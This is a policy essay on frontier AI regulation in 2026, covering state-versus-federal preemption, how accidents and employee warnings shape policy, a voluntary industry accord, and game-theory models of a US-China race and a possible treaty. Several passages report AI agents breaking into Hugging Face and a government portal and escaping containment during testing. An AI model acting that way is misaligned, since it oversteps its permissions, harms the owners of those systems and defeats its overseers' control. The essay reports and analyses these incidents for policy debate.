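State laws also changed what industry wanted from Congress. A company that faces no rules has little reason to support a federal law, but one that faces several states' rules may accept federal duties in exchange for preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that offered this trade. It would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. The draft borrowed heavily from California's law, applying to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its maximum penalty of $1 million a day was higher than California's.

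Campaigners attacked the preemption clause but not the whole draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that ARI began advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, days before the draft came out. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to the freeze. This opposition is some evidence against Transformer's view that a moratorium on frontier safety laws alone would have passed easily, though by then many more people were worried about frontier AI than a year earlier.

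The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, was narrower. It barred new state duties on developers in only three areas (risk transparency, audits and incident reporting) and protected state laws on children and general consumer protection. Those three areas are also the core of the California and New York laws, so frontier safety campaigners still had much to lose. On 19 November, 16 days after the Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed floor preemption instead. The advertising may have influenced her, but the election probably mattered more, since she no longer needed Republican votes to get a bill through the House.

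The best argument for a single national rule is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. If California's legislators require a developer to change how it trains a model, they also change it for Texans, who cannot vote them out. States may also define AI differently, as CCIA's Matt Schruers has warned. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium added that it would have given Congress time to act. Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, saw it as a "hand-forcing mechanism" that would push Congress into writing national rules.

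The cost argument is weaker here because frontier safety laws don't cover small firms. New York also changed its bill to resemble California's, and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet both states' deadlines. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, noted that many other industries already cope with rules that vary by place. Mowshowitz adds that Congress can override a bad state law after it causes trouble, so it need not ban such laws in advance. However, Congress acts slowly, which makes this less reassuring. Young's argument seems to get the incentives backwards, because companies that already had preemption would have much less reason to accept national rules.

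A harder question for campaigners is whether to accept a federal law that blocks stricter state rules if it offers strong protections in return. A law that required audits and created a power to suspend dangerous models would probably reduce the risk more than today's state laws do, even if states could add nothing to it. The main doubts are whether an administration that dislikes regulation would enforce the federal rules, and whether Congress would update them as the technology changed. Trahan's June proposal partly addressed the doubt about enforcement by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts that remain.

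Floor preemption avoids this choice but leaves out much of what would attract industry support and Republican votes, and Trahan still needs some Republican votes in the Senate as well as Trump's signature. Courts might also have to decide which state laws are "more protective" than the federal one, for example when a state has a shorter reporting deadline but lower fines. At the panel in Washington on 1 December, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers doubted how comprehensive any law would be. Fiefia's bill died in the Utah Senate, but he will be a member of that chamber next session and plans to reintroduce the bill then.

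## Do AI accidents and insiders' warnings do more than campaigns?

In 2025 campaigners stopped Congress from blocking state AI laws, but they could not get it to pass a federal safety law. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. Within ten weeks, more than 1,200 AI company employees had asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible, two senators had demanded answers from OpenAI, and six companies had signed an accord with the president. No campaign for AI safety had produced so much activity in Washington so quickly. But most of the results were voluntary, and some had other causes.

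### Why shocks favour people who are prepared

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US government about how health and transport policy changed. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that officials' worries, specialists' proposals and the political mood mostly develop separately. When they come together, often after a disaster or an election, a policy window opens briefly and a change that was politically impossible becomes possible. The window may close because officials think they have dealt with the problem, or because nobody has a workable proposal ready, so a bill that someone starts drafting after the disaster will often be too late.

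In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that does harm or points to greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. Such an event tends to help people who want change, since business does best on issues that get little public attention, but they have to be organised enough to use it. He found that earthquakes led to more sustained work in Congress than hurricanes did. Scientists and engineers were already pressing for better preparation for earthquakes, and no comparable group did so for hurricanes.

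Oil spills show how an accident can lead to a new law. For about 15 years Congress failed to agree on a law about who should pay for spills, largely because the House wanted to override state liability laws and the Senate did not. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against it, and left stricter state laws in place. The spill ended the deadlock, but legislators had argued over the main provisions for years beforehand.

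### Should campaigners plan for accidents?

Some campaigners conclude that they should prepare for AI accidents and publicise the ones that support their proposals. A politician faces the drawbacks of a new rule straight away and gets little credit for preventing a disaster, so warnings alone rarely persuade her. An accident shows voters the danger, which raises S in the earlier inequality, and it may also change the politician's own beliefs. Both effects will probably fade quickly, so a group that already has a draft bill and a list of sympathetic legislators can achieve much more than one that doesn't.

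Critics can fairly call it opportunism when a campaigner mentions only the accidents that suit her, and officials who notice will trust her less. A good test is whether her proposal would have made the accident less likely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a law that only required testing before public release would not have prevented the break-in. The FRONTIER Act does better because, as Crowell & Moring note, it covers developers' internal use of their models. But its power to suspend a model applies only to an imminent catastrophe, and the break-in fell far short of that.

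Laws passed in a hurry can also be bad. In 1962, news that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad revived a stalled bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had mainly wanted to lower drug prices. Congress dropped most of his price measures and required companies to prove that their drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide was that it was unsafe. The economist Sam Peltzman later argued that the law more than halved the number of new drugs, while its defenders say it removed many useless drugs. Preparing a bill in advance should reduce this risk, since one that has already been through hearings should contain fewer mistakes than one written in a panic.

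The most serious objection to preparing for accidents, at least for people who fear extinction, is that the strategy relies on harm. An accident has to be bad enough to frighten legislators but mild enough that they can still act afterwards, and nothing guarantees that one like that will come before a catastrophic one. Campaigners don't have to wait for an accident, because a draft bill is useful without one. But they would still gain politically from the accidents they want to prevent, and their opponents will point this out.

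### From the break-in to the accord

The White House had begun to change its approach before the break-in. On 7 April Anthropic announced that Mythos, a model it had not released, could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software. The announcement alarmed national-security officials and financial regulators, and Fortune (2026) reported that the administration's hands-off approach began to shift markedly afterwards. In early June Trump issued an order setting up voluntary reviews of new models. Anthropic's announcement and the open letter from Trump's own supporters could both help explain the order, but the break-in cannot, because it became public only in July.

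Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress introduced two bills on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act had been public in draft since June. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that pose an unacceptable risk, according to Lieu's office (*OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). Two days is very little time to write a bill and find a sponsor in the other party, so the break-in probably affected the bills' timing and the attention they got much more than their content.

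On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. A copy of the list made that day had 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir 2026), and the total had reached 1,224 a day later.

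The warnings grew stronger in September. On September 6, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

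The companies' leaders then made their own proposals. On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Three days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordination on the pace of progress. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), from legislators in New York, Illinois and California, had already called on companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, because the legislators expected governments to move too slowly.

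The break-in clearly led to the Senate's inquiries. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every case in which its agents had escaped containment. In his letter (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026), he argues that the case shows the need for his own bill on independent audits. Josh Hawley, who had introduced that bill with him a year earlier, planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP. Both senators were on Segerie's short list of legislators who would accept political harm for the sake of safety. The accident gave them a reason to press harder for a cause they already supported.

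They also pushed for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators were negotiating a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models while overriding state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But the election was seven weeks away, and by 16 September Everett and Gold judged the window for acting before the election "essentially shut" (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

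The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of leading AI companies became public on 30 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) treats it as part of a response to the summer's breaches. But Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. If so, the break-in may have widened the investigation but did not start it.

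The accord of 29 September has several plausible causes. Basu presents it as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but only three weeks after Coxon's resignation, and just before an election in which AI had become a problem for Republicans. Campaigners contributed too, because a threat to legislate is more believable when bills already exist. The day after the election, Emil Michael, a vice chair of Trump's AI task force, said the government had to give the public confidence in the companies. Otherwise, he feared "535 legislators writing a piece of regulation that could kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He was describing the task force's work, but the same fear would explain the accord. Most likely, the accident and the insiders' warnings made inaction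 look bad, and the threat of a law made a voluntary agreement attractive.

### Binding rules since the accord

By early December Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on what one should contain. The administration has concentrated on existing law. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and it has told companies to report incidents. The Justice Department set up its own task force, whose duties include advising on rules that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

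The federal AI measures that had legal force, or came closer to it, had other causes. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues describe it as part of the scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. Members of Congress had proposed closing that loophole years earlier, so the scandal helped a different group that already had a proposal ready. The Senate also passed the data-centre permitting bill by 62 votes to 33, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*, but the House still has to pass it. Local opposition to data centres explains that vote far better than the break-in does.

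California moved faster. OpenAI backed four bills there, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and children's use of chatbots. Governor Newsom signed two of them in September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. California legislators normally introduce bills by February, so these very probably predate the break-in. OpenAI's support may have made them easier to sign.

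### Why employees' warnings carry weight

Employees know things that campaigners can't find out. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. But employees have a reason to keep quiet, because their pay and shares depend on their company's success.

Suppose, for illustration, that a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that frontier AI is seriously dangerous. A campaigner would probably warn her in either case, say with a 90% chance if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. That warning should raise her estimate only to about 14%. An employee with valuable shares rarely speaks out. If there is a 20% chance that he does so when the danger is real and a 2% chance when it isn't, his warning should raise her estimate to about 53%.

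This works only if the warning goes against the employee's interest. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees risk little by signing a letter that their employer likes. If the chance of signing were 60% when the danger is real and 30% when it isn't, the legislator's estimate would rise only to about 18%.

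Companies may gain from such warnings. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that smaller rivals could not meet. Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states while publicly calling for safety. Coxon's resignation is more convincing than the letter because he gave up his job and, according to NDTV, left before his equity vested.

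The letter was also mild. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz replies in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that its careful wording allowed so many people to sign. He is probably right, but legislators learn less from a statement that almost anyone could accept.

Some employees still don't feel free to speak. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter saying confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies, as The Hill reported. Six of the 13 were anonymous, as were 267 of the first 1,134 people to sign *Pacing the Frontier*. California already protects employees who report dangers, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks federal protection might win large majorities in both parties.

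Employees are also hard to replace, so a threat to leave can carry weight. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate him. The threat worked because nearly everyone joined it and had another job waiting, but its purpose was to bring Altman back, not to slow the company down.

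Nobody has organised anything comparable for safety. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening it was published, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google, according to a count Mowshowitz cites. The signatories did not threaten to do anything if the government ignored them. Employees have had some success with narrower demands, such as when OpenAI's staff objected to Greg Brockman's political donations.

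Employees have far less influence over the government. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. Someone who believes this could accept all of the employees' warnings and still refuse to slow down.

### A promise without a penalty

In the one-page accord, the companies agreed to control their models during training and use, have internal teams check those controls, hire outside auditors, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing whatever the auditors find. Trump called the accord "morally binding". TNOnline's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reports that the companies will coordinate the work through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

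These are real commitments, and anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is much harder to know whether the company will act on the auditor's advice. Suppose an auditor says that a new model needs two more months of safety work, which would cost the company $500 million. The company risks only bad publicity if it releases the model anyway. If it expects a 30% chance of being found out and a $1 billion loss if that happens, its expected loss is $300 million. That is less than the cost of the safety work, so it releases the model.

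A fine might not be enough either. The $1 million a day in the draft FRONTIER Act would add at most about $60 million over two months, so the company would still go ahead. A power to suspend the model would work better, because the company could not earn the $500 million by ignoring the auditor.

The accord might gain some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission has often accused firms of deceiving consumers when they broke their own published privacy policies. A company that advertises independent audits and then ignores them might face a similar case. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has promised to enforce existing law strictly but has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that shut out competitors. It is uncertain whether he would bring such a case, especially against a company that had signed an agreement with the president.

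The accord could also end the opportunity for action that led to it. Kingdon observed that officials lose interest once they feel they have dealt with a problem. After the signing, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei also signed, but called the accord only "a start".

The November elections have since given campaigners another opening. In early December a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Members of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House are preparing for the next accident. They plan to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using contacts in industry and intelligence to work out what happened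 and advise Congress.

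## Does winning over one government matter if others carry on?

If American campaigners persuaded Congress to halt frontier AI development, Chinese companies could carry on, and the United States would lose its lead. Americans might be no safer, because a superintelligence that escaped human control in China would threaten them too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

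This objection lets politicians refuse campaigners without losing many votes. A senator can tell worried voters that she shares their fears but will not let China win. If most of them accept this, few will switch sides, so S in the earlier inequality falls. Asking for a treaty makes this excuse harder to use, because a treaty would bind China too. But the senator can still support a treaty in principle and blame China when nobody negotiates one. Campaigners do better to ask for something she can do without China's agreement, such as funding research on how to check that other countries comply.

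### When racing pays

In a simple model, two equally capable countries, A and B, can each race towards superintelligence or pause. The first to build it safely scores 100 and the other scores 0. If either loses control of it, both score −100. A country that races while the other pauses always reaches it first. If both pause, they learn to build it safely and then have an even chance of being first, so each has an expected score of 50.

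If both governments think racing carries a 10% risk of losing control, a country that races alone expects a score of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. If both race, each expects 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35. The last column gives the scores if both think the risk is 60%.

| What the two countries do | A's score at 10% risk | A's score at 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 |
| A races, B pauses | 80 | −20 |
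| Both race | 35 | −40 |
| A pauses, B races | −10 | −60 |

At 10% risk, A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. They both race and get 35, although they would have got 50 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the race objection assumes that countries are in one.

If A puts the risk at 60%, it no longer wants to race against a country that has paused. But if it expects B to race, it still prefers to race, because it might at least win safely. In this example, the two countries can keep to a pause only if both put the risk above 25% and trust each other. Changing one government's mind is not enough. If A thinks the risk is 60% and B still thinks it is 10%, B will race whatever A does, so A will race too.

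Voter pressure can have a similar effect to fear of losing control. Suppose both governments think the risk is 10%, but A's leader would lose votes she values at 40 points if she raced. Racing alone would score 40 for her, less than the 50 from a joint pause, so she wants a treaty. If B races, she still prefers to race, because racing scores −5 and pausing scores −10. If the votes were worth more than 45 points, she would pause even if B raced, and B would win. A campaign in one country can therefore make its government willing to sign a treaty, but it does not remove the other country's reason to race. Voters can also encourage racing, by punishing a leader who seems to be losing to a rival.

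### The self-interested case for a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues use a fuller version of this game to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe is C times as bad as winning is good. The outcome also depends on how far ahead one country is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

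Under the paper's formula, two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with fairly low uncertainty both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each should pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does. Anyone who thinks losing control of AI could mean extinction may well put C above 8.9, so the paper appears to support even a unilateral pause.

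That last result depends on the odd assumption that a country pausing while its equal rival races still wins about 18% of the time. This describes a careful developer better than one that has stopped. In the simpler table above, where a paused country never wins, pausing alone can be the better choice only if catastrophe is certain.

The results also change if one country has a lead, so that it would win four times in five when both make the same choice. By the same formula, the leader should pause whatever the other does once C passes 2.9, while the country behind should join the pause only if C is above 3.1. American limits on chip sales to China may therefore make an American pause easier to justify and a Chinese one less likely.

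The model also favors a pause because in it, as in the table above, a mutual pause always ends with somebody building superintelligence safely. If researchers never learned how to do that and a joint pause were worth only 10 points, two governments that put the risk at 10% would both prefer the race, while two that put it at 60% would still prefer the pause.

The 15% figure comes from surveys that asked researchers about advanced AI in general, so it doesn't measure how much riskier racing is than caution. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both countries agree about the danger, and they leave out domestic politics, which they list as a limitation. Their evidence that governments are growing more worried is mostly from 2023 and 2024, and includes President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked, and the safety summits, which moved on to other subjects. The events of 2026 would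 have been better evidence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven writers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Still, the paper seems right in its main point that whether countries are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on what their governments believe about the danger.

### What a treaty would need

da Rui and Fournes agree that pausing alone is no long-term answer. They want a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with a permanent body to enforce it, and think it requires:

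- a public mandate visible enough that leaders gain by signing;
- agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible choice;
- enough political will in several major powers to make refusing unattractive;
- a technical and legal framework that is ready to use;
- the capacity to turn a sudden event into political action.

They think PauseAI can help supply the mandate, the political will in major powers and the capacity to use a sudden event. They leave elite agreement and the framework mostly to experts and policy organisations. A movement can plausibly build a mandate in a democracy and prepare for an accident. It is much less plausible that it can supply political will in the major powers, because one of them is China.

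Nuclear testing shows why an international framework matters. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with almost no warning. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same, and within two months the three governments signed a treaty that allowed only underground tests. Public fear of radioactive fallout helped bring about the treaty, but so did the Cuban missile crisis and each side's ability to detect the other's atmospheric tests. China did not sign, and it tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

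An AI treaty would be harder to check. Large data centres are difficult to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether one is training a new model or answering users' questions. Inspectors would probably need access to the chips or the companies' records, which neither government has offered.

### What Britain, the EU and Australia can do

Campaigners outside the United States and China are mostly pressing governments of countries with few frontier AI companies. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the company's American owner could move the work abroad.

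A smaller country can host talks. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration on AI risks at Britain's 2023 summit. Burnham will have another chance to host talks when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, since the United States and China are both members.

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If other countries could take 35 points from whichever country raced, racing alone at 10% risk would score 45 in the table, and both A and B would prefer a joint pause. This illustrates da Rui and Fournes's point that a country loses more by holding out as more countries act. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a company could delay its European launch and continue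 training.

The Netherlands has more leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government already stops ASML from selling these machines to China. Using the same power against American companies or their suppliers would be a far harder decision, because the Netherlands depends on the United States for its defence.

Australia has shown how a smaller country can promote a treaty. At the 1996 negotiations in Geneva, India blocked a treaty banning all nuclear tests, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The United States and China signed the treaty but have not ratified it, and it has never come into force. Australia also has a direct interest in preventing AI accidents. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, OpenAI's agents broke into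 an Australian government portal.

Sceptics say that only the American and Chinese governments matter, because most of the computing power and nearly all the leading companies are in their countries. Roussel and colleagues include only two players in their model for much the same reason. The American government can also retaliate against other countries' rules, and Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hit American firms. In November he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, other governments will have less frontier computing in their countries to regulate.

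A treaty would achieve little without both powers, as the sceptics say. Other countries can put more pressure on a power that refuses to join, but probably not enough on their own to change its mind. British campaigners who win a frontier AI law would therefore gain some protection at home and give their government a better claim to lead talks, but they would not stop the race.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

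The United States and China are already talking about AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue, though officials had also met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI. After Trump and Xi's summit in Washington that week, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

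Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover best practice for testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). On 19 November Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the other leaders at the summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). The next day, back in Washington, he said that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but gave no details or timetable.

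Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The agreement Bessent described is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which was that humans should decide on any use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor the new agreement.

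None of these agreements limits the development of AI. Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Keeping humans in charge of major military operations probably requires little sacrifice from either government, so the promise is weak evidence that they would accept a more demanding one. The incident channel may be more useful if both governments come to fear losing control, because they would then need reasons to trust each other. It would do much less to change the mind of a government that thinks it can win safely.

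Campaigners probably had little influence on the talks. The protests that demanded a treaty just before the Shenzhen summit were small, and the two governments had already planned the meeting in September. But Trump's promise of guardrails followed an election in which AI had hurt his party, and a series of technology outages after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. He may have wanted something to show worried voters. He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

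### Can public pressure reach Beijing?

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, and independent groups need official approval to organise. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors mostly tolerated online criticism of the government but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. Those censors try to prevent the kind of constituency that politicians can "see and count".

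Chinese officials sometimes give way to protest. In 2007 thousands of people marched in Xiamen against a chemical plant, and the authorities moved it to another city. In late 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns broke out in several cities, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. The virus was already spreading beyond the government's control and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have affected the timing. In both cases people were objecting to something disrupting their own lives. China has no visible movement against superintelligence, and a demand to slow a strategic technology would be much harder for Beijing to accept.

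Chinese scientists and security officials probably have more influence over Beijing's AI policy than voters do. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, has joined international calls for limits on dangerous AI. The head of China's Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. Beijing therefore seems more likely to change policy through what Charbel-Raphaël Segerie describes as a belief funnel, in which policymakers come to take the danger seriously themselves, than through voters' threats.

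Beijing also has reasons to distrust American proposals. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown while asking Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips. China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026), and the state-run *Global Times* called his essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Xi has been promoting open-source AI for developing countries. That is hard to combine with a pause because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

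American voters can influence Beijing mainly by changing what their own government offers. Kennedy's 1963 promise not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere carried little risk, because it lapsed if other countries tested. A president could make a similar conditional offer to pause frontier AI training, with inspections, and China's answer would be better evidence of its position than either side's speeches. The United States has not yet made such an offer, so the claim that China would refuse is untested.
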